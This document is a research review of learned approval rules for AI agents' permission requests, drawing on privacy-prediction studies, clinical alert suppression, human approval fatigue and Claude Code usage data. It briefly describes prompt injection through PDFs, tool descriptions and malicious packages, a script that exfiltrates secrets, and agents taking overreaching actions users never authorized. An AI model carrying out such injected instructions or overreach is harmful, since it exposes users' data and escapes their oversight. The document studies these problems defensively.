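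Wu and colleagues then built a predictor from two methods. Collaborative filtering, which many recommendation systems use, predicts one person's answer from the answers of people with similar records. It works well for familiar requests but cannot handle a type of data that nobody in the record has judged. The second method, in-context learning, puts examples into a language model's prompt instead of retraining the model. The researchers gave OpenAI's o3-mini a participant's past decisions, age range, education and attitudes to privacy, and it returned a prediction of the next answer with a confidence level. The combined version also included the collaborative filter's suggestions for the 35% of requests where the filter's confidence was high.

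With no history for a participant, the combined predictor was right 66.9% of the time. A history of one to four queries raised this by 10.8 percentage points, and the full history of four to 16 queries raised it to 85.1%. One query can involve several pieces of data, so one to four queries come to about eight decisions on average.

| Queries in the person's history | Refused requests the model would grant | Approved requests the model would refuse |
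|---|---|---|
| None | 30.6% | 34.3% |
| 1–4 | 25.4% | 20.9% |
| 2–8 | 21.2% | 16.4% |
| 3–12 | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| 4–16 | 15.2% | 14.8% |

The first few queries mostly taught the model what people would approve. Needless refusals fell by more than a third, while false allows fell by only a sixth. Without any history, the model was slightly less accurate than a rule that always shares, because 69% of the test decisions were approvals. But the model was safer, since that rule would have granted every request that people refused.

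The test used 7,563 decisions, of which 2,319 were refusals. At 85.1% accuracy, the model would have allowed about 350 of the requests that people had refused and refused about 780 of those they had approved. That is one false allow for every 21 or so decisions. At the earlier price of $0.50 per prompt, automating all the decisions would be worthwhile only if the average false allow cost less than about $11, even before counting the wrongful refusals, and a leaked bank login could easily cost more.

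### How many prompts the confident predictions save

Wu and colleagues raised the accuracy to 94.4% by letting the model decide only when its stated confidence reached 0.91. The model then made 25.9% of the decisions (roughly 1,960), leaving the rest to the person. About 110 of the model's decisions were wrong. Collaborative filtering on its own did slightly better, with 95.8% accuracy on 27.3% of the decisions.

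Even the 26% overstates the saving, because Wu and colleagues trained and tested the model only on "always share" and "never share" answers, the only ones that express a lasting preference. These made up about 45% of answers when the assistant asked for data it needed. In the other 55%, participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time. A system that respected this and automated only its confident predictions would answer about one request in nine by itself.

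It would also save prompts mostly where a mistake matters least. The model predicted every decision about fitness goals and hobbies correctly, and participants agreed with each other about these. They disagreed about payment details, where the model was right only 59% of the time. It was far too cautious with payment details, refusing 87.5% of the requests that people had approved. It was most often too permissive in the social domain, which included text messages and dating apps, where it granted 23% of the requests that people had refused.

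The model's accuracy varied just as widely between individuals, averaging 97.6% for the fifth of participants it predicted best and 69.7% for the fifth it predicted worst. One participant shared freely in travel, health and smart-home scenarios but refused in finance, shopping and social ones. The model was right about this person 49% of the time, which is about chance, probably because it applied the generous answers to the areas where the participant was strict. A developer who approves almost anything in a test folder and almost nothing in production would pose the same problem unless the model could distinguish the two settings.

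The participants also made all their decisions in one session of about 18 minutes, and those decisions did not affect their real data. The study can show that people's answers are fairly consistent over that time, but not whether a learned rule still fits three months later.

### Mistakes by the agent, and mistakes by the person

People delegated less when the assistant mistakenly asked for unnecessary data. The proportion of participants who chose "always share" at least once fell from 82.8% in scenarios where it asked only for necessary data to 74.4% in scenarios where it also asked for unnecessary data. The proportion who chose "never share" at least once rose from 68.0% to 78.8%. Only five scenarios contained these mistakes, so participants had fewer chances to choose either answer, which may explain some of the drop in "always share" but not the rise in "never share". An approval history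 from a period when the agent behaved well may therefore overstate how much freedom the person would allow it after an error.

Participants also made mistakes. Wu and colleagues had determined in advance which data each tool needed, so they could judge the answers by a standard other than the participants' own preferences. By that standard, 97% of participants shared something unnecessary at least once, and 90% did so for at least 15.4% of the requests they saw. People overshared the name of an online workspace, which seems harmless, in 88.9% of cases. They were far more careful with Social Security numbers, which they withheld 46.3% of the time even though the task required them.

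Participants were more likely to overshare when they wrongly thought the task needed the data. Before deciding on permissions, they picked the data they expected each task to need. They shared 78% of the unnecessary items they had picked, compared with 38% of those they had not. For the unnecessary items they had picked, they chose "always share" 30.2% of the time and "never share" 9.5%, so about three-quarters of the lasting answers allowed the assistant to share data the task did not need. A model that learned to reproduce these answers perfectly would overshare just as often, and an accuracy test would count each instance of oversharing as a correct prediction.

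The published accuracy figures may not cover requests for data that a task doesn't require. Wu and colleagues state that they consider only data that the tasks required, except in their analyses of agent mistakes and oversharing. If this includes the prediction test, the requests the model wrongly allowed were for necessary data that people preferred to keep private, and nobody tested how the model responds when an agent asks for too much.

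An attacker might also influence the predictions. Brian Sathianathan, chief technology officer of the software company Iterate.ai, warns in Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* that instructions hidden in a PDF or a tool's description could gradually change what data the system treats as necessary. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous language can mislead the in-context part of their model. The collaborative filter is less exposed because it uses fixed labels for types of data and ignores a request's wording. Wu and colleagues did not test either part against a deliberate attack.

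### Phone permissions

In an earlier study, *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017) tested prediction on requests that real apps had made. They installed a modified version of Android on volunteers' phones in early 2016 and analysed the records of 131 people who used it for more than 20 days. Apps on these phones tried to use sensitive resources, such as location data or text messages, about once every six seconds. Once a day, the phone asked its owner whether she would have allowed a request that had just occurred.

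The researchers collected 4,224 answers, and 60% of them were refusals, whereas developers approve most of what coding agents propose. The refusals were also hypothetical, because the app received the data whatever the owner answered. Some people might have refused less often if refusing had meant losing a map or a message.

Wijesekera and colleagues compared their predictor with ask-on-first-use, the method Android had recently adopted. The phone asks the first time an app wants a certain type of data and applies that answer to every later request. This works like a standing allow-rule, except that it also saves refusals, so the study directly compares a saved rule with a learned one. The predictor used the person's earlier answers in similar situations, together with context such as whether the app was visible on the screen. One version learned from about 24 randomly chosen questions per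 person. The other started from a model of other people's answers and asked the same 12 or so questions as ask-on-first-use.

| Method | Questions per person | Median accuracy, everyone | People who varied their answers | People who nearly always gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask-on-first-use | 12 | 84.6% | 64.5% | 93.3% |
| Learned from random questions | 24 | 92.2% | 75.5% | 99.2% |
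| Learned from first-use questions | 12 | 96.8% | about 80% | nearly 100% |

In the main results, the learned rule cut the error rate from 15.4% to 3.2% with no extra questions. The last row covers only answers given after the first-use questions, so it is not strictly comparable with the other rows, but the improvement over a saved rule appears in every column.

The last two columns are more informative than the headline figure. Wijesekera and colleagues found that 53% of participants, whom they called Defaulters, either allowed or refused at least 90% of requests and did not vary their answers according to whether the app was visible. The other 47%, the Contextuals, did take visibility into account. Because Defaulters were the majority, the median for the whole group mostly reflects how well the model predicted their decisions. For Contextuals, even the best version of the model was wrong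 about one time in five.

A learned approval rule therefore looks most accurate for people who give the same answer to everything. Some of them may have a firm and considered policy, while others may be approving or refusing without thinking, and the accuracy figure is equally high for both. Wijesekera and colleagues warn that frequent prompts could lead to habituation and make the answers less reliable as training data.

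The version that learned from 24 questions made false allows in 4.2% of decisions, compared with 10.0% for ask-on-first-use. Phones handle so many requests that even the lower rate would produce many false allows. If both rates held for a request every six seconds, apps would get data against the owner's wishes about 600 times a day under the learned version and about 1,440 times a day under ask-on-first-use.

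Ask-on-first-use may perform even worse in practice than in this comparison, because Wijesekera and colleagues simulated it using only requests that exposed sensitive data. In an earlier study, they found that 79% of first requests exposed none, for example because the app was only checking whether the phone had a location service. The owner's answer to such a harmless request would also apply to later requests that did reveal her location. The standing allow-rules of coding agents have the same weakness when the first command that matches a rule is much safer than later ones.

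The researchers also ran a version that updated after each answer and tested it on the most recent 20% of the data, where it was right 93.8% of the time. This is the closest any of these studies comes to testing an adaptive threshold as a developer would use it, although six weeks is too short for standards to slip much.

Phone makers did not adopt prediction as their main method. According to Wu and colleagues, smartphone platforms have largely converged on run-time prompts, in which people decide manually about each type of resource. The 2017 design required phones to send data about their owners' behaviour to a trusted server, which may have been one obstacle. The evidence for prediction still came from research prototypes eight years after a study in which it made less than half as many false allows.

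### Learning which hospital alerts to hide

Hospital software warns clinicians when an order looks wrong, such as when two drugs interact, and records whether they change the order or override the warning. Overriding a warning corresponds to approving the order, and hiding similar warnings in future corresponds to auto-approving such orders. Hospitals have a strong reason to try this. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) cites override rates as high as 96%.

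In *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) trained several models on 6,453 prescriptions that had triggered alerts at a teaching hospital in Taiwan. The inputs included the patient's gender, the diagnosis, the drug, the department and the physician's identity. The best model, a neural network, correctly classified 87% of the alerts that physicians accepted and 83% of those they rejected. The abstract gives its overall accuracy as 85%. The results section gives 88.5%, which is impossible because overall accuracy must lie between the rates for the two groups.

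Poly and colleagues propose hiding an alert, or showing it less intrusively, when the model expects the physician to reject it. Their figures imply that the system would hide about 430 of every 1,000 alerts, including 75 that the physician would have acted on. As a safeguard, they suggest e-mailing each physician a weekly list of all the alerts, but a week may be too long to wait if the patient has already taken the drug.

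A stricter threshold can hide far fewer of the alerts that users would act on. Graafsma and colleagues describe a study by Liu and colleagues (2022) that used 3.5 million medication alerts from an American university hospital. With the threshold set to keep at least 99% of the alerts that users would act on, the best model filtered out 54% of all alerts. Out of 1,000 alerts, it would hide 540, at most one of which a user would have acted on. Users would act on only 19% of the remaining alerts.

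In *Use of machine learning to predict clinical decision support compliance* (2021), Baron, Huang and colleagues studied roughly 60,000 alerts about duplicate laboratory test orders at eight American hospitals. They aimed to predict which alerts clinicians would accept, so that the software could show alerts where they were most likely to have an effect.

In all three studies, an "important" alert means one that the clinician would have accepted, so hiding an alert that the clinician would have wrongly overridden does not count as an error. Poly and colleagues' model uses the ordering physician's identity as an input. A physician who dismisses every alert would therefore soon see very few, even though that physician may need them most.

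### Whether the overrides were right

Judging whether an override was right requires looking at the patient's record. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* did this for drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers randomly selected eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. They judged 338 of the 496 overrides (68.2%) appropriate. The other 158 exposed patients to risks including heart damage, dangerously low blood pressure and serotonin syndrome, a potentially fatal drug reaction.

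A model that predicted these 496 overrides perfectly would have hidden all 158 warnings that the clinicians should have heeded. Its predictions would have been 100% accurate, but only 68% of the decisions it predicted were right. The gap may be smaller among clinicians who override less, but the software had already screened out many clinically unimportant interaction warnings, so the overridden warnings were not just the usual false alarms.

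A second review of medical records, *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, shows how a low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on the alerts that matter. Only 7.3% of the alerts were clinically appropriate, and physicians responded inappropriately to 6% of all alerts. Almost twice as many of these inappropriate responses were to appropriate alerts as to inappropriate ones. In 1,000 alerts, then, 73 were appropriate, and physicians mishandled roughly 39 of those, or about half. A system that imitated these physicians would agree with the reviewers most of the time, because most alerts were inappropriate, but it would still mishandle about half of the appropriate ones.

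Overrides also depend on how many alerts the clinician sees. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* found that each additional reminder in a patient visit was associated with a 30% lower likelihood of accepting any one of them. If that held for five extra reminders, the likelihood would fall to about a sixth of its original level. An override recorded on a crowded screen may therefore be a poor guide to what the same clinician would do if the alert appeared alone. Once a model has hidden half of the alerts, people may pay more attention to the rest, and the old record will underestimate how many of the hidden alerts they would now accept.

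Clinicians have long disagreed about which alerts to hide. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2008), in *Turning Off Frequently Overridden Drug Alerts*, showed commonly overridden interaction alerts to 18 physicians and six pharmacists and asked whether the hospital could safely turn them off for everyone. They concluded that several of the reasons given for hiding alerts were questionable on safety grounds, and the paper's subtitle describes the opportunities for doing it safely as limited. More recently, *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warned that models trained on users' responses may perpetuate poor clinical decisions. As its title suggests, it looks instead for statements that the patient has tolerated the drug, which are evidence about whether the drug would harm that patient.

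### Learning from errors, results and expert judgement

Other hospital systems try to find mistakes instead of predicting what the prescriber will do. Graafsma and colleagues reviewed ten studies of machine learning for medication alerts, and only those by Liu and by Poly predicted users' responses. In the studies that measured alert numbers, alerts fell by 14% to 90%. The largest cut came from a Korean children's outpatient system trained on 1,609 known prescription errors. It reduced alerts from 1,613 to 158 a month and, in testing, detected 81% of errors.

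Pharmacists routinely check physicians' orders, so their decisions can provide labels that don't depend on the prescriber's own attention. Balestra and colleagues predicted which orders would need a pharmacist to step in. Their model caught 99% of these but cleared only 37% of the orders that needed no action. Corny and colleagues compared a system combining rules and machine learning with a standard alert system on 3,364 orders that pharmacists had reviewed. The combined system found 74% of the orders that needed intervention, and 74% of its alerts were correct. The standard system found 69%, and 54% of its alerts were correct. None of the errors the combined system missed was life-threatening. A coding team could similarly train its approval rule on the changes that a second engineer later reverses, instead of on the first engineer's clicks.

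The review also includes a commercial error-detection system, MedAware, at a hospital in Israel. Its alerts were clinically relevant 85% of the time, compared with 16% for the older rule-based system, but the total numbers do not show the same advantage.

| System | Alerts per 1,000 prescriptions | Clinically relevant alerts | Alerts that changed practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older rule-based system | 371 | 59 | 20 |
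| MedAware | 4 | 3.4 | 1.7 |

*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* states that MedAware caused over eight times as many prescribing changes as the older system. According to the figures in the review, this is true per alert, but the older system led to more than ten times as many changes in total. It also produced more than 300 irrelevant alerts per 1,000 prescriptions. MedAware ran in addition to the regular alerts, so the hospital kept the old warnings. A hospital that replaced the older system with MedAware could lose many useful warnings even if every per-alert quality score improved.

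Reviewers who examine only the alerts a system raises also cannot find the errors it missed. *Partnerships to advance patient safety* reports that reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample of MedAware alerts at two Boston hospitals clinically valid. This is good evidence that the system's warnings are usually worth reading, but not that the prescriptions it didn't flag were safe. Acceptance rates are even weaker evidence, because they measure agreement with the clinicians whose judgement is in question. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, clinicians accepted 56.55% of the roughly 10,000 alerts raised by a system called MedGuard, which is far above the usual rate.

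Predictions about laboratory tests can sometimes be checked against the test result rather than a clinician's opinion. Liang (2025), in *SmartAlert*, describes a system that predicts when a repeat test will give a stable result and then advises against ordering it. *Prevalence and Predictability of Low-Yield Inpatient Laboratory Diagnostic Tests* also predicted test results, with a threshold chosen so that about 95% of its predictions of a normal result would be correct. Such predictions can be checked only if someone still runs the test, so a hospital that followed the advice would need to keep running a random share of the tests to avoid one-sided feedback.

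The evidence closest to patient outcomes comes from a system that did not learn from decisions. Graafsma and colleagues cite a trial by Bakker and colleagues (2024) in which intensive care units switched, at randomly assigned times, to a set of only those drug-interaction alerts assessed as clinically relevant to intensive care. Patients then received 12% fewer high-risk drug combinations. Showing fewer warnings can therefore make care safer if the warnings are chosen by how dangerous the drug combinations are judged to be. The trial did not test choosing alerts based on overrides, and none of the ten studies in Graafsma and colleagues' review reports whether fewer patients came to harm. Hospitals had put only two of the ten systems into practice, and no study had checked its model on data from another hospital.

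## Experiments and interviews on how carefully people approve

A prediction study can show that a model reproduces a person's decisions, but reviews of hospital records found that many such decisions were wrong. Researchers can directly measure how carefully people approve an agent's actions by showing them a request they should refuse and counting how many refuse it.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

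Anthropic published such a test in August 2026, in the article announcing that auto mode would become the default for several Claude Code plans. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

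The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers refused only six that auto mode allowed.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The 95% interval for the human rate is about 11.6% to 15.8%. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have blocked 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. If the two kinds of miss were unrelated, testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, but they refused six. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to spot too.

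Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat, so the later commands were probably no harder to judge. The drop looks like habituation, but Anthropic does not say whether it randomized the timing of the swap, and the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who click quickly. Even if habituation explains the whole drop, it is the smaller part of the problem, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session.

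Under the earlier cost rule, this drop raises the chance of harm needed to justify a prompt. With a possible loss of $10,000 and an interruption cost of $0.50, a prompt early in the session is worth showing when the chance of harm exceeds about 1 in 3,400. After 50 prompts, that chance must exceed 1 in 1,000.

The results warrant caution because Anthropic paid for the study and used it to justify a product decision in the same article. The article does not list the commands. It also does not report how often testers or auto mode refused harmless ones, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

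The testers also had no code of their own to lose, and some may have reasoned that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. That probably lowered their refusal rate, although knowing they were being evaluated may have raised it. Finally, because each tester saw only one planted command, the results give only an average across people. Everyone might catch about one dangerous command in seven, or a seventh of people might catch nearly all of them. The difference matters for an approval system because only a careful person's history is worth learning from.

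The 89% figure is limited because the danger was visible in the text of the commands. On his weblog, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant manual approval, but pointed out that it would still have let 11% of the commands through. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a package includes instructions for the agent to run a second, malicious package before the tests.

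*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested approval systems on commands with hidden harms. In one task, the agent runs the repository's dependency-checking script, which reads a file of secrets and tries to send it out. Neither the request nor the command reveals this. On one set of tasks, Claude Code with its own classifier caused harm in 62.7% of cases. Replacing the classifier with the paper's own system, CAPER, which also considers a command's observed effects, reduced the rate to 6.9%. On another set, the rate fell only from 14.8% to 10.0%. A person who saw only the text of the script command would have had no more information than the classifier did.

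### Rules written in advance

If people approve carelessly when prompts arrive, they might do better to decide beforehand. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The user's stated goals required 11 of these, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven, which included buying a lounge pass and reading private messages, were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

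One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model allowed eight actions and passed ten to the participant, including all seven cases of overreach. Before the day began, people in the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information. Five harmless actions fell outside these categories and ran automatically.

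| Condition | Participants | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach approved when prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% | 40.3% |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 54% | 46.1% |
| Rules written in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 40% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than automated review (interval 3.2 to 25.8), but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 rule-writers later, without random assignment. In the initial randomized sample, with only 16 rule-writers, the gaps were larger, at 25.0 and 19.0 points.

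Few legitimate actions were blocked in any group. People who approved each action let 94.1% of the required actions go ahead, compared with 96.9% for those with automated review. Completion was also high with written rules, although "never" rules blocked 11 required actions, about 3% of the total in that group. The rules did not reliably save time. Participants who used them needed 129 seconds on average, including the time spent writing them, compared with 142 seconds for those who approved each action.

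Written rules protected people poorly because most of them left the decision to a later prompt. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 went ahead because of an "allow" rule.

The approval rates in the last column of the table come from an exploratory analysis and do not show that writing rules makes people less careful afterwards. Participants in the other two groups saw a prompt for all seven overreach actions, but rule-writers saw prompts only for actions where their own rule was "ask". Their "never" rules had already removed 31 actions, which they would probably have refused.

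This selection may not explain the whole gap. The rules settled 46 of the 245 overreach actions without a prompt. If participants had seen all 46 and refused every one, their approval rate would still have been 54.3%. The rest of the difference could be due to chance, the later recruitment, or the many other differences among the three designs.

Before the task, participants said how they would want an assistant to handle similar actions. In 56 cases, a rule-writer who had answered "never" later got a prompt for the matching overreach action, and in 24 of them she approved it. Some people may have reconsidered once they saw the details, and others may have approved without paying attention. An approval history would record the 24 approvals but not the earlier answers.

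Yan suggests using a user's repeated answers under "ask" to propose narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one regular recipient while still asking about new ones. The user would have to confirm each rule, which adds a deliberate decision unless people confirm rules as automatically as they approved the messages.

People in Yan's experiment refused far more of the bad requests than Anthropic's testers did. They read descriptions in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach, which gave them good reason to keep checking. In the invoice experiment by Hossain and colleagues, where half the requests broke a rule, people with a conventional prompt refused 45%. Anthropic's testers saw one planted command in a whole session, which is closer to ordinary use. The tasks differ too much to isolate the effect of how rare bad requests are, but a detection rate measured where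 they are common may well be too high for ordinary use.

### Fatigue or earned trust

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they make these decisions at work. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, half of them based in Sweden, and sorted the answers into recurring themes. They then surveyed 115 practitioners to see how widely others shared those experiences, and 107 of them answered the questions about permissions.

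A third of those 107 said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and a fifth approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but said that after enough similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another said they had three hours to deliver something, read none of the generated code, and shipped it once it passed a test. Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, habit or delivery pressure rather than a preference. They warn designers of adaptive systems not to treat it, by itself, as evidence that the person wants the same decision in future.

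The opposing view is that repeated approval reflects earned trust. A developer who has watched an agent run tests 200 times without trouble has some evidence that test runs are safe, and studying the next request closely would waste her time. The same survey also supports this view. In it, 31.8% of respondents said they monitor an agent less after it has performed reliably, and 57.0% were more willing to grant permission to a tool or vendor they trusted from experience or reputation. About three-quarters said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests.

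If people pay attention when something unusual appears, then inattention to routine prompts does little harm, and a long run of routine approvals is a fair basis for automating them. Anthropic's experiment is evidence that people don't, because most testers approved a clearly dangerous command that arrived among routine ones. A defender of the trust view could reply that several of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees relax when the agent works in a controlled environment, and the testers were in one, so they may have trusted the environment rather than the command. A study in which developers face a planted command in their own code could distinguish between these explanations.

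The evidence from Salerno and colleagues makes it likely that fatigue and trust both produce approvals, sometimes from the same person, but interviews and surveys can't show how many come from each. In the survey, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions and 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with a refusal rate of 13.6% unless the two groups behave very differently. The respondents were volunteers who chose from prepared answers, and the researchers did not observe them using an agent.

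The approval history, even if it includes response times, cannot show whether people approve familiar requests quickly because they recognize them as safe or because they have stopped checking. The difference appears only when they receive a request they should refuse.

### Planted test prompts

A system can create that situation deliberately by planting a test prompt that asks the person to approve an action she should refuse and the agent never proposed. The system intercepts the answer, so nothing runs even if she approves. The share of planted prompts she refuses is an estimate of her detection rate. Anthropic did this once per tester, but a deployed system could repeat it with the same person.

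*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a draft framework for describing what a financial institution's agents may do, proposes testing how carefully people review the agents' proposed actions. The institution would periodically insert wrong but harmless proposals and measure how many the reviewers catch, how long they take, and how often they edit or refuse real proposals. If the logs showed reflexive approval, the framework would classify the agent as one that handles whole tasks alone and asks for help only when it needs to, even if the software still requested approval for every material step. The paper gives no data on how well the tests work.

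Measuring one person's detection rate takes many tests. If a developer refuses 15 of 20 planted prompts, her estimated detection rate is 75%, but the 95% interval runs from about 51% to 91%. If she answers 200 real prompts a week and the system adds two tests a week, reaching 20 tests takes ten weeks. Adding ten tests a week shortens this to two weeks, but she is interrupted 5% more often than she would be without tests.

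The estimate can then be used to discount approvals that the person gave while her attention was low. The following calculation is our own. If a harmful action has a chance d of being refused, an approval counts as only d of a fully checked action. Adding these up over the history gives

effective checks = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ

where each d is the detection rate at the time of that approval. This sum replaces the number of actions in the rule of three.

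Suppose a developer has approved 300 package installs without a refusal, 100 of them early in a session and 200 after the fiftieth prompt. If she detects harmful installs at the same rates as Anthropic's testers, 17% early and 5% after the fiftieth prompt, her approvals count as 100 × 0.17 + 200 × 0.05 = 27 checks. The 95% upper limit on the rate of harmful installs is then about 11%, compared with 1% if all 300 approvals counted in full. A reviewer with a steady detection rate of 75% would have 225 checks and a limit of 1.3%. Showing that harm occurs less than 5% of the time takes about 60 actions known to be clean, or about 440 approvals from a reviewer with a detection rate of 13.6%.

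The discount assumes that people have an independent chance of catching each harmful action and that the planted actions resemble the harm that matters. Tests that use only obvious deletion commands could make the approval history seem like stronger evidence about subtler harm than it is.

Planted prompts must also use actions that are clearly wrong, because a prompt about a disputed action would measure risk tolerance as much as attention. Turan had three simulated reviewers label the 125 agent actions from his fatigue study, and they agreed only moderately. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. These reviewers were language models, so the figures are weak evidence of how often people disagree.

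The system should keep the answers to planted prompts out of the ordinary approval history. Otherwise, a developer who caught five fake installs would be penalized for paying attention by getting more prompts about real ones.

Testing may change the behaviour it measures. Developers who know that some prompts are tests may read all of them more carefully, which is useful, but the measured rate then applies only while the tests continue. If developers learn to recognize the tests, the measured rate will be too high. Frequent tests could also inflate it by making bad requests more common than in normal work.

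### Whether fewer prompts restore attention

One argument for adaptive thresholds is that people who get fewer prompts should read the remaining ones more carefully, and Turan's simulations assume this. In one simulation, an attacker hides a malicious action among harmless ones. When the system sends 88% of routine actions for review, the attack succeeds 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When it sends 26%, the attack never succeeds after fewer than about 100.

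The benefit appears smaller in Anthropic's figures. If asking less often kept every reviewer at the early-session rate, detection would rise from 13.6% to about 17%. But reviewers would see fewer of the harmful actions, since the system would auto-approve some of them. They would catch more in total only if the remaining prompts contained at least 80% of the harmful actions. For a reviewer whose detection rate would otherwise have fallen to 5%, about 29% would be enough. Choosing the right prompts may therefore matter more than reducing their number.

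People may be able to do better than the early-session rate. A developer who sees three prompts a week might examine each one closely because prompts are rare, or she might approve them because she assumes the system has already filtered out anything dangerous. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but this helps only if they read those requests more carefully than the testers read the planted command.

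In Yan's experiment, people with automated review answered ten prompts instead of 18, and both groups' prompts included the same seven overreach actions. Those with fewer prompts approved slightly more of these actions, 46.1% compared with 40.3%. The difference could be chance, and 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone, but the result doesn't suggest that fewer prompts made people more careful.

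A better test would randomly assign developers to frequent or rare prompts in their own projects for several weeks, then plant one dangerous command for each developer. If the true detection rates were 5% and 17%, about 100 people per group would give an 80% chance of finding the difference. Distinguishing 13.6% from 17% would take about 1,750 per group. Researchers could add a third group whose prompts depend on a threshold learned from each person's own answers. None of these studies tested whether people approve more or less carefully when they know each answer changes what the system asks them next.

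## Usage records from deployed tools

Companies that make coding agents have records of people who work on their own projects for months at a time, and of far more people than any experiment has included.

### Approval rates and saved rules

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. In August, Anthropic reported 97%. It did not publish the time periods or user groups behind the two figures, so the rise could come from newer users, a better agent or less careful reading. A learned rule would respond to all three in the same way. If it treated all prompts as one action type and required a 95% approval rate before it stopped asking for permission, it would keep asking at 93% and stop at 97%.

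Anthropic thinks 97% is high enough to suggest many users click through by reflex, and points out that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. The contrast shows that people will push back on an agent, but a plan contains many decisions. If a user had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each decision, she would reject a plan with 16 decisions about 39% of the time.

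A careful reviewer would also approve nearly all requests if nearly all of them were safe. OpenAI's Auto-review approves about 99% of the requests it receives, a higher share than Claude Code's users approve. Trębacz and colleagues report that it still refused 90.3% of overeager actions (those beyond what the user authorized) in a synthetic test.

Saved rules are better evidence because they show which actions people no longer want to check. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow-rule for shell commands. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter such as `python`, which in practice allows almost anything.

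Anthropic does not make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule let the agent run any code, and in the second, about a quarter of active users did. Anthropic also reports that the share grows by roughly five percentage points every five weeks, which cannot continue for much more than a year because the share would pass 100%.

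About 62% of users had either used the prompt-skipping mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in the prompt-skipping mode. Trębacz and colleagues found one configuration file at OpenAI that always allowed `codex exec --yolo`, a command that starts another copy of Codex with no restrictions.

Because feedback is one-sided, these shortcuts leave gaps in the approval history for some of the agent's most powerful actions. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that people still see.

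### How oversight changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced Claude Code users who signed up after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from checking each action in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

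That account is reasonable, but the higher interruption rate is weak evidence that people are watching for danger. Someone who reviews every action before it runs can stop the agent by refusing approval, so they have less need to interrupt it. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some of the corrections may have prevented harm, but preventing harm was not among the five most common reasons. Interrupting an action after it has started also works much better when the action is a clumsy edit than when it is deleting a database.

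The users with 750 sessions were probably also unusual, since they had to average about five sessions a day to reach that number between 19 September and 18 February, when the figures were published. They may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. Anthropic also notes that the default settings required manual approval, so some of the change may be people changing the settings to match a preference they already had.

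Usage by Anthropic's own employees is better evidence of earned trust. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and an agent can succeed at a task while doing damage along the way.

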